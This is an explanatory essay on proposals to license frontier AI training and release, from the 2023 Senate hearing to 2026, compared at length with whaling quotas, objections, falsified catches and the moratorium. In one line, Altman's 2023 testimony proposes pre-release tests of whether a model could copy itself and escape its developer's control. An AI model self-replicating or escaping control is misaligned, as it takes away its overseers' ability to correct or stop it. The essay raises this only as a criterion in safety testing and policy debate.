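# Licensing AI development, compared with whaling and other licensed activities

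## What an AI licence is and how the idea arose

A licence is permission from an authority to do something that would be unlawful without it. Governments require licences to run a bank, sell a medicine or generate nuclear power. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and AI companies have argued about whether to require them for training or releasing the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Under such a rule, a company would have to convince an authority before it acted, rather than act first and answer for the results afterwards.

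In a town that licenses the sale of alcohol, a bar owner must apply to the council for a licence, and selling even one beer before the council grants it is an offence. The council can attach conditions, such as a closing time, and take the licence away if the owner ignores them.

The town could deal with bars in other ways. If it requires only notification, the owner sends in a form and can open without approval, though the council may send an inspector. Ordinary registration puts the bar on an official list and has much the same effect, but it becomes a licence if the council can refuse to list a bar and unlisted bars may not trade. Certification is a mark of quality, given for example by a brewers' association that checks the cellar. A bar without it can still open, though drinkers may prefer a certified one. Liability lets the owner run the bar as she likes but makes her pay if her carelessness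 injures a customer. A ban closes all bars, including the good ones. Every licensing law also includes a ban, but allows particular people to be exempted from it.

A law on AI could combine several of these, and writers do not always distinguish them. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a licensing system as one in which developers "register with a government body" that then requires them to follow certain practices. This is a licence in the strict sense only if developers must wait for the body's agreement before they start, and the word "register" does not make clear whether they must.

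### What there is to license

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. The numbers start out random, so the model is useless at first. Training changes them little by little as the model works through enormous amounts of text and other data. This can take months and requires thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, which the developer often rents from another company. People in the field call the calculation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

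Once training is over, the developer can release the model. The developer may keep the weights on computers it controls and let customers use the model through a website or an app. Or it may publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A model released this way is called an open-weight model. A developer can also use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment.

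A town council might license a bar's owner, its building or a single evening's party. Similarly, an AI licence could cover the company, the data centre, the training run or the release. Smith uses the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI developed using Microsoft's computers. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, while OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and later another to offer the finished model to customers. A legislature could also combine these licences into one, or require only a release licence but make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. Smith is rightly wary of leaving everything to the release stage, because thieves could copy the weights from a badly guarded data centre before the authority had seen an application.

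The choice between licensing companies and licensing models matters, though *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on rules for the most capable models, mentions it only in a footnote. With a company licence, the authority examines a developer's security, staff and record once, and the developer can then train successive models under standing conditions. If each model needs its own licence, the authority examines the model itself, which is what might be dangerous, but this delays every new model.

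### Who decides, on what evidence, and what happens afterwards

A licensing system needs an agency to issue the licences, and Smith thought no existing US agency was clearly suited to the job. The Commerce Department had experience with export controls on advanced chips and was taking on work in AI testing, while the Energy Department had its national laboratories and long experience handling nuclear secrets. Many people wanted a new agency. Any of these would have to hire machine learning experts, most of whom work in industry and universities.

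To get a licence, a developer might have to show that its weights are safe from theft, that testers have tried hard to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model (red-teaming), and that it will monitor the model for problems after release. Some proposals ask for a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. A training licence is harder to assess because the model does not exist yet, so the authority can judge only the developer's precautions and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. Even for finished models, a licence based on tests is limited by the quality of those tests. In January 2024, Smith called the science of evaluation "very much in its infancy" and pointed out that leading developers were still discovering new abilities and safety problems after release.

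The rule for missed deadlines can change what a licence does in practice. Suppose the council has thirty days to answer the bar owner and doesn't. If silence counts as consent, she can open, and a council with too few staff to reply in time has in effect turned its licence into a notification with a waiting period. If silence counts as refusal, the council has imposed a ban that nobody voted for.

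The last choice is how a licence ends. An authority may suspend it at once and hold a hearing later, or it may have to prove a breach first. Anderljung and colleagues point to European banks, which need a licence to operate and can lose it under conditions set by law. An AI company that loses its release licence can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. For such a model, the decision before release is almost the only one that matters.

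### From the Senate hearing to the white paper

The idea had some public support before any AI executive took it to Congress. Anderljung and colleagues cite a US poll from January 2022 in which 52 percent of respondents favoured a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Licensing became a prominent proposal in Washington on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed it in testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

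Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows Senator John Kennedy asking each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman first proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He then proposed safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. PBS (2023) reported that he proposed "a U.S. or global agency".

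Altman proposed licensing only for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a scheme vast enough for the technology, he replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall. Altman said the easiest answer was a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the licensing rules would apply, and that it would have to move as algorithms became more efficient. He would have preferred a line based on capability, and gave as examples a model that could help create new biological agents or one that could manipulate people's beliefs. Less capable models would fall under a lighter framework, so that start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers could carry on.

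The other two witnesses disagreed. Gary Marcus, a professor and AI researcher, wanted something like FDA review, in which the developer must show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought the rules should apply to particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections, and saw no need for a new agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Although Marcus supported prior review, he also raised the danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it oversees. He warned that the rules might achieve little except to impose so much burden "that only the big players can do it". Richard Blumenthal, the senator in the chair, who had spent much of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around 'em" if the new agency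 lacked money and scientific expertise.

Two months later, the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues argued for the idea more fully. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They started from three properties of frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed; developers cannot reliably stop a model in wide use from doing harm; and models spread quickly, through theft or open release, to people who could not have built them. They thought voluntary standards would probably not be enough. A regulator with power to investigate and fine developers would be stronger, but it could fine them only after a violation. They therefore set out a third option, requiring a government licence "to widely deploy a frontier AI model, and potentially to develop it as well".

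That "potentially" applies to the more contentious half of the proposal, a licence to develop a model (in effect, a training licence). Licences to release a product are already familiar from areas such as drug approval. The paper gave several reasons for licensing development too. Someone may steal or leak a model before its release. Companies use new models internally and try them out with paid testers, so the boundary between development and deployment is blurry in practice. Some models may never go on general sale but still matter a great deal, for example by producing inventions that the developer then sells. The paper also found precedents for controls at this early stage. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, screen their staff and accept inspections. The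 paper suggested that the conditions for an AI developer include protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

*Frontier AI Regulation* said that licensing "is only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and that it might be an excessive burden for the systems of 2023. In a summary with the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed among their open questions whether a licensing regime was "both warranted and feasible right now". They also conceded that readers might suspect co-authors from AI companies of tilting the paper towards their employers' interests, and called the suspicion healthy. The paper is therefore better read as a case for preparing to license than as a call to begin at once. Politicians moved a little faster,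 and later in 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley included licensing of advanced models in a bipartisan framework for legislation.

### Altman's change of position

By then the best-known advocate of an AI licence was Altman, the head of a company that would need one, but he did not remain an advocate. On 8 May 2025 he testified to the Senate again, this time before its Commerce Committee. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) records the chairman, Ted Cruz, asking how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Fortune (2025) judged the testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023. Cruz's wording was loaded, and a person could reject a heavy-handed licence while accepting a light one. Altman also told another senator that self-regulation was not sufficient. He explained his change of mind only by saying that experience had left him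 "more afraid that it could go too far". That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 argument, which tied the need for a licence to the growing power of the models, because the models had become more powerful since.

Reports from 2026 are clearer about the licence itself. People familiar with Altman's message to Congress said he was urging it to reject any requirement of federal approval before release and to pay for more government testing instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Stanciuc sums up the request as "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them".

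That September, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman welcomed a federal framework of "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" and said that OpenAI now writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to raise capability significantly. An applicant for a training licence would have to submit something much like these safety cases, but no outside authority can yet review them and refuse permission to train.

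Altman's reversal does not show whether licensing is a good idea, since as a company's chief executive he had business reasons to favour it in 2023 and to oppose it later. Supporters mainly claim that a frontier model could do more harm than its developer could ever compensate for, so the check must come before the harm. Opponents mainly claim that requiring prior approval would slow a useful technology on weak evidence and protect the few companies rich enough to comply.

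### What the older licences can test

Both camps argue from existing licences, none of which resembles AI in every respect. Whaling involves an international commons. Whales cross borders and belong to nobody, so one government's restraint achieves little if another lets its fleet keep hunting. Frontier AI has a similar difficulty, since a model from a permissive country can do harm in a strict one. When Senator Dick Durbin asked in 2023 how an international authority could regulate AI fairly, Marcus answered that this was "probably over my pay grade". Governments have decades of experience trying to regulate whaling internationally, much of it discouraging.

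A medicine is a product whose maker must submit evidence to an authority before selling it. The history of medicines is the most directly relevant to a release licence because it covers both how much harm the tests catch and what patients lose while they wait.

Nuclear reactors are the closest guide to licensing data centres that can train frontier models, because both are large, expensive and hard to hide. Reactor licensing also gives some idea of how slow or expensive permits affect an industry.

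In embryo research, the licence covers the research itself, before anyone knows the results or whether they will lead to a product. A training licence would put AI developers in much the same position. The question is whether an authority can set a limit on the work allowed within a science and maintain that limit as the science advances.

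## Whaling quotas and national permits, 1946 to 1982

In the early twentieth century, most companies that hunted whales in the Antarctic needed a licence from Britain, which controlled South Georgia and other islands with sheltered harbours. Crews had to bring dead whales to a shore station, or to a factory ship moored in a bay, so the British authorities could limit the number of stations, moorings and catcher boats. They also banned killing calves and their mothers. In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, the fisheries scientist Sidney Holt describes how companies escaped these rules in the mid-1920s by using factory ships with a ramp in the stern, up which a crew could haul a whale on the open sea. These ships needed no harbour and therefore no British licence. The Antarctic catch rose from 14,000 whales in the 1927–28 season to more than 40,000 three seasons later.

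A convention signed in Geneva in 1931 required each state to license the whaling ships flying its flag but set no limit on their catch. According to Gambell (1993), in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, it had little effect in the Antarctic because some whaling countries did not join, notably Germany and Japan, both new to Antarctic whaling.

### The Commission and its rules

Fifteen governments signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington that December, and it is still in force. It created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which each member government has one vote. The IWC sets limits for the whalers of all member countries together, but each government, not the IWC, decides who may hunt under its flag. A government can also issue special permits to kill whales for research, outside the limits. If an international body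 for AI worked the same way, it would agree on common requirements, but American and Chinese developers would still apply to their own governments for licenses.

The limits are in a Schedule attached to the treaty, which sets detailed rules on protected species, hunting seasons, closed waters, minimum sizes and the maximum catch. Most IWC decisions need a simple majority, but a change to the Schedule needs three-fourths of the members voting, so four of fifteen voting members can block one. Changes must be based on scientific findings and take into account the interests of the whaling industry and its customers. The IWC may not limit the number or nationality of factory ships, or give any ship or group of ships its own quota.

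Even a change that wins three-fourths of the votes does not bind a government that objects in time. If no member objects within ninety days of the IWC's notice of the change, it binds them all. If one government objects, the change is on hold for everybody for another ninety days. Other governments may object until that period ends or until thirty days after the last objection received in it, whichever is later. After that the change binds only the governments that have not objected, and an objector remains exempt until it withdraws its objection. In 1951, for example, Australia objected to one sub-paragraph about sperm whales. According to the IWC's circular on the case, *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*, the other amendments took effect on 18 November, but this one could not take effect until 20 February 1952.

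The second waiting period protects governments from having to obey a limit that a competitor has escaped, but it also lets objections spread. In 1955 the members voted to lower the Antarctic catch limit for a later season. The Netherlands objected, and seven other governments then did the same. Gambell doubts that governments would have approved the convention without this escape clause. That is a serious defence of the clause, since a country outside the treaty has no obligations under it, even to report its catch. But the clause also let the countries with the largest fleets, whose restraint mattered most, exempt themselves whenever a limit began to hurt them.

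Article IX leaves enforcement to the same governments, each of which prosecutes its own whalers and reports their offences to the IWC. The 1946 Schedule required at least two inspectors on every factory ship, to keep watch around the clock, but the government whose flag the ship flew appointed and paid them. The IWC had no inspectors of its own and could not fine a company or take away its permission to hunt.

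### The blue whale unit

The original Schedule allowed factory fleets in the Antarctic to catch 16,000 blue whale units a season. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Whaling companies had worked out similar equivalents in the 1930s from the amount of oil in each species, to limit production and keep up the price. The total of 16,000 came from three scientists who did not know how many whales there were. Holt reports that the Norwegian delegate who proposed it later admitted it was "just a bit too much".

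Suppose a fleet catches 1,000 units every season. At first it takes 600 blue whales (600 units) and 800 fin whales (400 units). Some years later blue whales have become scarce, and it takes 50 of them (50 units) and 1,900 fin whales (950 units). Eventually it finds no blue whales and takes 1,200 fin whales (600 units) and 2,400 sei whales (400 units). The fleet has reported the same total each time and broken no rule.

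Income from fin whales paid for the voyage, so the gunner could still shoot any blue whale he came across. He had good reason to, because one blue whale counted as much as two fin whales toward the quota and took only one chase. A fleet that hunted only blue whales would have stopped once there were too few to pay for the fuel.

The catch shifted from blue whales to smaller species. In 1930–31 blue whales supplied more than 80 percent of Antarctic production. Between 1961–62 and 1978–79, by Holt's figures, the factory fleets took about 2,200 blue whales, 89,500 fin whales, and 118,300 sei whales and similar Bryde's whales. The blue whale unit was easy to count and measured oil fairly well, but it was a bad measure of the danger to any one species. A compute threshold for AI could have a similar weakness if computation turned out to be a poor guide to what a model can do.

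Scientists advising the IWC favoured separate limits for each species as early as 1954. Norway and the Netherlands opposed the idea, and in 1963 the IWC kept the blue whale unit as "the only practical method of regulation that could be administered". It decided to drop the unit in 1971. *USA Gets Tough on Whales*, Fitter's report from that meeting, welcomed the decision but called the next season's quota "again unrealistically high". In June 1972 an IWC committee agreed on Antarctic quotas of 5,000 sei whales and 2,000 fin whales. The N.Z. Press Association converted these into 833 and 1,000 of the old units, which together were less than an eighth of the 1946 limit.

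### The race for a shared quota

Each week during the season, governments reported their fleets' catches to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics in Norway. The Bureau estimated when the total would reach the limit, and the season closed for every fleet on that date. A captain who held back left more whales for his rivals, so companies bought bigger ships and more catcher boats. In 1949–50 there were 18 factory ships with 216 catchers. Two years later, 20 factory ships with 270 catchers competed for the same 16,000 units. In 1956 the fleets had to stop on 4 March, although the official season ran into April. People in the industry called the race the "Whaling Olympics". No government could stop it by licensing fewer ships of its own.

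The obvious remedy was to give each country a fixed share. The convention did not allow the IWC to do this, so the five countries with Antarctic fleets began separate talks in 1958. They quickly agreed on 20 percent for the Soviet Union, but Japan, Norway, Britain and the Netherlands argued about the remaining 80 percent until 1962. Norway and the Netherlands left the convention in 1959, and the IWC suspended the catch limit for two seasons to make it easier for them to return. The final shares were 33 percent for Japan, 32 for Norway, 20 for the Soviet Union, 9 for Britain and 6 for the Netherlands.

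The quarrel over quotas became petty. Under the *Supplementary Arrangements for the Regulation of Antarctic Pelagic Whaling*, the Dutch could have 45, 60 or 70 extra units, depending on how much of their quota they had caught by a certain date. The Dutch fleet never came near the 900 units it had fought for, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham's history of Soviet whaling, *Too Much Is Never Enough*. It caught 615 in the season before the agreement and 457 in the next.

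A country could sell its share of the quota along with a factory ship. Japan bought British, Norwegian and Dutch ships largely to get their shares, and often scrapped the ships. By 1964–65 it held 52 percent of the quota. The number of expeditions fell from 21 in 1961–62 to 15 three years later. Fixed shares probably helped cause this drop, though whales were also getting harder to find. But fixed shares could not protect the whales while the total quota was far above what the stocks could sustain.

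### Advice that the Commission set aside

In 1954 the IWC's scientists thought the stocks could sustain a catch of about 11,000 to 12,000 units. They expected the members to reject such a large cut, so they recommended 14,500 as a first step, but the IWC kept the limit at 15,500. Holt thinks the scientists were playing politics, and they did concede much of the cut before the bargaining began. One of them, the Dutch biologist E. J. Slijper, argued for years that the evidence of decline was too weak to justify a cut. In 1958 his colleagues asked for the catch of each factory ship, which might have settled some of their questions, but they could not get it because the companies' figures were commercially sensitive.

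In 1960 the IWC decided to appoint three experts in population dynamics from countries that did not hunt in the Antarctic, and promised to bring the limit into line with their findings by the end of July 1964. The experts, who included Holt, reported in 1963 that blue whales and humpbacks were in danger of extinction, and that the fin whale stock could support a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units. The IWC banned humpback hunting throughout the southern hemisphere and protected blue whales in most of the Antarctic. The members considered overall limits of 4,000, 10,000 and 12,000 units, and chose 10,000.

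According to Holt, many of those who voted for a limit of 10,000 units wanted 4,000. They expected the whaling countries to object to the lower figure, which would have returned the limit to 15,000. The objection procedure therefore raised the limit even though no country used it. The fleets caught only 8,429 units that season, so even this limit did not reduce their catch.

At the next meeting no proposal won enough votes, so there was no official limit. The chairman of the scientific committee, Johan Ruud, resigned because the IWC kept ignoring its advice. In 1965 the members finally agreed on a limit of 4,500 units, and they lowered it to 2,300 by 1971.

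Better evidence might not have persuaded the companies sooner. Holt cites the mathematician Colin Clark, who compared the growth rate of a whale population with the return on other investments. If whales increase by 3 percent a year and other investments pay 8 percent, an owner who cares only about profit does best to kill most of the whales, sell the oil and invest the proceeds elsewhere. This would be true even if one company owned every whale. By Clark's reasoning, ending competition between companies would not have been enough, and someone with interests other than profit had to set the limit. The IWC left the decision largely to governments that were protecting their own whaling industries.

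### The secret Soviet catch

Much of the data behind these arguments was false. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate, from secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers, that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, about a third. In the southern hemisphere, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks when it had killed 48,721, and four southern right whales, a protected species, when it had killed 3,368. Two Soviet fleets took some 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand soon had to close for lack of whales. In 1962–63, the Soviet Union's official share of the Antarctic quota was 20 percent, but it took almost 34 percent of the catch.

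Soviet whaling fleets worked to production targets that planners in Moscow set without regard to the number of whales. The planners often made one year's catch the next year's target. Crews who met the target earned a bonus of 25 to 60 percent of their salary.

The Soviet ships carried inspectors, as the Schedule required, and the inspectors knew about the illegal catches. Their report on the fleet *Dalniy Vostok* in 1966 recorded that 4,391 of the 6,006 whales it caught, or 73 percent, were taken in breach of the rules. In 1968 inspectors on the same fleet forbade the crews to hunt undersized sperm whales. Moscow then suggested by telegram that the inspectors work with the captains to meet the target, and the hunting went ahead. The inspectors' employer also owned the ships, set the targets and sent the catch figures abroad. A government that regards its AI companies as a national asset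 would have a milder form of this conflict of interest when it inspected them.

The false reports also led the IWC to make bad rules. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported many of them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, which were already overhunted.

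Other countries suspected the Soviet Union of violations. Holt and his two colleagues found the Soviet figures so odd that they left most of them out of their calculations, and a Soviet captain, Alexey Solyanik, told Holt that the group "should not waste too much time" on the figures. But the convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, and Norway feared that an open accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the treaty.

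An earlier accusation had achieved little. In 1955 Japan alleged that the *Olympic Challenger*, a factory fleet under the Panamanian flag, had caught humpbacks outside the permitted days. Panama's representative replied that its inspectors were trustworthy, and the IWC merely changed the layout of the form for reporting offences. The Soviet Union was also not the only country to falsify its figures. Several countries reported a suspiciously high number of whales at or just above the minimum length, and researchers later documented false records at Japanese coastal stations.

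Russian scientists published the true catch figures only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whale biologist Berzin, describes the speech in which one of them confessed to the fraud before 1,500 scientists.

### Observers from other countries

Norway proposed in 1955 that each factory ship carry an observer of another nationality who would report directly to the IWC. The IWC had no power to regulate methods of inspection, so the members first had to amend the treaty, which took until 1959. The five Antarctic whaling countries agreed on a scheme in 1963, but it came into force after their ships had left for the south. The Soviet Union then refused to accept observers until the others had renegotiated its share of the quota, and the agreement expired in 1966 without being used. Observers finally sailed with the fleets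 in the 1972–73 season.

Ivashchenko and Clapham date the end of the large-scale Soviet fraud to the introduction of the observers. A secret Soviet report from the early 1960s had put the illegal share of the country's Antarctic catch at 60 percent and predicted that international inspectors would end the illegal catch. In 1971–72, the last season without observers, the Soviet fleets took about 2,134 units on a quota of less than 1,000. The observers probably deserve much of the credit for the change, but the IWC also introduced separate limits for each species in the season they started, and by then few large whales were left to poach.

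The observer scheme had a serious flaw, because Soviet and Japanese ships carried each other's observers. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time, and some of its observers knew about illegal catches and went along with them. Others were easy to distract. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how catcher boats radioed ahead when they had killed a forbidden whale, so the factory ship's crew could keep the observer busy for the half hour they needed to cut it up. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

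Observers could do nothing about catches that an objection had made legal. For the 1973–74 season, the IWC set an Antarctic limit of 5,000 minke whales, a small species that fleets had begun to hunt as the larger ones ran out. Japan and the Soviet Union both objected and agreed to take 4,000 each. Together they legally killed about 7,700, over 50 percent more than the limit.

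## The whaling moratorium, its exceptions and its enforcement

By the early 1980s most members of the IWC no longer hunted whales. Åman's *On the edges of extinction* describes how the IWC turned from a "whalers club" into a body concerned mainly with conservation. In 1982 the Seychelles proposed a moratorium on all commercial whaling, and the members adopted it by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. A change to the Schedule needed three-fourths of the votes cast, so the proposal would have failed if two of the 25 had voted against it, though the conservation group WWF calls the result a comfortable win.

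The moratorium on commercial whaling is a quota of zero. The International Whaling Commission (IWC)'s *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* contains the new paragraph 10(e), under which limits on killing whales "for commercial purposes" would be zero for every stock from the 1985/86 season in the open sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. By 1990 at the latest, the IWC was to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

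The IWC never set those other limits. In 1994 it approved a cautious method for calculating safe catches, the Revised Management Procedure, but according to Whale and Dolphin Conservation's *International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013), the commission did not add the method to the Schedule. Any limit above zero would need three-fourths of the votes, so the rule that had once helped whaling countries block cuts now helped their opponents keep the moratorium.

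The moratorium applied only to whaling "for commercial purposes", so it allowed aboriginal subsistence whaling, in which communities hunt mainly for their own food. The IWC sets limits for these hunts, usually for several years at a time. For example, it allowed St Vincent and the Grenadines a total of up to 20 humpbacks over the 2008 to 2012 seasons. Inuit in Greenland and Alaska also hunt under such limits. Aboriginal hunters killed 369 whales in 2023, according to IWC data in Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. Japan wanted a similar exception for four of its coastal whaling communities. The International Whaling Commission's *Press Release* (2011) mentions Japan's repeated requests for a small "relief" catch, which the IWC never granted.

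### Objections and American sanctions

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union used the objection procedure to exempt themselves from the moratorium. Paragraph 10(e) came into force for all other members on 3 February 1983, according to a note on the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection that July. The IWC could not make the other three withdraw theirs, but the United States had two laws it could use to hurt their fishing industries.

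Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the secretary of commerce can certify that a country's nationals are undermining an international conservation agreement. The president may then restrict imports of fish (since 1992, of any product) from that country, or do nothing. The Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979 gave the president less discretion by requiring the government, after a certification over whaling, to cut the country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half.

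Those fishing grounds were worth much more to Japan than whales were. In 1984 Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988, and in return the United States did not certify it. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required certification, but the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 in 1986. Japan withdrew its objections in stages between May 1987 and April 1988. The United States certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and halved its fishing allocation, and Soviet commercial whaling ended two years later.

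This pressure was hard to repeat, because American boats were taking over the fisheries and foreigners had less and less access to lose. In 1988 the United States certified Japan for its research whaling and took away its remaining fishing rights, but Japan kept whaling. Norway killed 752 minke whales in 1986 and 1987, then suspended its commercial hunt under threat of sanctions. It resumed the hunt in 1993, still under its original objection. The Clinton administration certified Norway but imposed no trade sanctions. In 1998 the International Whaling Commission complained in a resolution that Norway had again raised its quota, despite three earlier resolutions calling on it to stop.

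### Whaling for research

When Japan gave up its objection, it turned to special permits under Article VIII of the convention. The IWC's scientists can criticise such a permit but cannot block it. The whalers must process the carcasses as far as practicable, so Japan could lawfully sell the meat. Japan started an Antarctic research programme called JARPA in 1987 and a larger one, JARPA II, in 2005.

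Australia sued Japan over JARPA II in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, had to decide whether Japan was killing the whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia offered four criteria for scientific research. The Court declined to adopt them or to define the term itself. It also declined to let Japan's government, which had issued the permits, settle the question.

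The Court first asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research, and accepted that it broadly did. It then asked whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, which depended on whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Officials' private motives did not matter. The Court accepted selling meat to help pay for research, but not killing more whales than the research reasonably needed.

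JARPA II aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, while the first JARPA had aimed for about 400 minke whales. The two programmes had much the same subjects and methods, so the Court saw little reason for the minke target to double. Japan had also calculated the samples inconsistently, using a twelve-year research period for fin and humpback whales but a six-year period for minkes. A shorter period requires more whales each year to detect the same trend. The Court found no clear explanation for the six-year period or for choosing 850 from the possible figures.

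The actual catches weakened Japan's case further. Its whalers killed 853 minke whales in the first season, about 450 in a typical later season and only 103 in 2012–13. Over the first seven seasons, they killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Protesters at sea caused some of the shortfall. But Japan argued that the smaller catches could still produce useful science, and the Court took this as a sign that the targets had been too high.

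Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. According to Vice, the Court also criticised the lack of studies on whether the research could succeed without killing whales. Australia had argued that it could. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* mentions satellite tags, skin samples and photographs as alternatives. Eco-Business' *Whaling in the Antarctic* reports that the Court also criticised Japan for letting "funding considerations" influence the programme.

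By 12 votes to 4, the Court held that the permits fell outside Article VIII. Japan had therefore broken the moratorium, as well as a separate ban on most factory-ship whaling and the rules of the Southern Ocean whale sanctuary, and it had to revoke the permits. The *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* rejects the majority's conclusion that Japan, despite its assurances, was not genuinely conducting research. The judges disagreed partly about how far an international court should second-guess a government on science. But the majority's approach was fairly modest, since it tested Japan's numbers against Japan's own aims.

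Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. In October 2015 it told the United Nations that it would no longer accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about living marine resources. It then started another programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. The judgment had ended JARPA II, but Japan could still issue new permits, and now Australia could not easily take Japan back to court.

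### Leaving the IWC

In September 2018 the IWC rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced its withdrawal on 26 December and left on 30 June 2019. Its ships stopped hunting in the Antarctic and began commercial whaling in Japanese waters the next day. In *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*, Japan's Fisheries Agency says it still calculates catch limits using the IWC's scientific method. The limits published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs are all below 1 percent of each species' estimated population. Japan's exit ended the Antarctic hunt that Australia had gone to court to stop, but it also removed Japan from the IWC's control.

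Iceland did not object to the 1982 moratorium, so it was bound by it. It left the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1992 and applied to return in 2001 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept paragraph 10(e). The IWC's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001) records a vote of 19 to 0, with 3 abstentions, against the reservation. Sixteen other members considered the vote illegal and refused to take part. Iceland could then attend the meeting only as an observer.

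Iceland rejoined the following year with a reservation that in effect let it object to the moratorium twenty years late. The Dutch Treaty Database contains formal protests from Argentina, Mexico and the Netherlands, and Mexico said it would not regard Iceland as a member. But Iceland kept its seat, and it has used the reservation to justify commercial quotas since 2006.

### The hunts in 2025 and 2026

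Norway's 2026 quota was 1,641 minke whales, and its whalers killed 418, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026). The quota was 235 higher than the year before, and ORCA's *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota* attributes the increase largely to unused quota carried over from earlier years. High North News puts the North Atlantic minke population at more than 100,000, so the hunt takes well under 1 percent of it a year.

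*Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026) reports that an interim government in Iceland issued whaling licences in December 2024 for 2025 to 2029. The country's only active whaling company, Hvalur, did not hunt in 2025 but killed 93 fin whales in 2026. The limit was 150, but Skessuhorn's *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (2026) explains that the licence reserved 34 of these for waters off the east coast, too far from Hvalur's station to tow the whales there. The company could therefore kill only 116 in practice. Bad weather kept its two boats in harbour for about 25 of the season's 94 days.

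Iceland's government has promised a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently. Kristján Loftsson, the head of Iceland's last whaling company, expects to survive it because earlier bills did not pass, according to *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026). But the government has a majority in parliament, according to *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), so this bill has a better chance than a private member's proposal. In a June 2026 poll, 41 percent of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it.

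Japan's whalers killed 60 fin whales, 143 Bryde's whales, 35 sei whales and 55 minke whales in 2025, according to ORCA's *Japan’s 2025 whaling season*. They filled their quotas for fin and Bryde's whales but not for sei and minke whales, and produced about 1,530 tonnes of meat against a target of 2,000. The total quota for 2026 is 412 whales, according to World Animal News' *Japan’s 2026 Whaling Season Underway As 412 Whales Face Slaughter*.

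### How much the moratorium achieved

In the decades before the moratorium, whalers killed about 38,000 whales a year, according to OceanCare's *IWC Remains Vitally Important* (2024), a defence of the IWC by campaign groups. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018) counted 38,539 whales in total that Japan, Norway and Iceland had killed since 1986, or about 1,200 a year. The three countries' latest annual catches total about 800.

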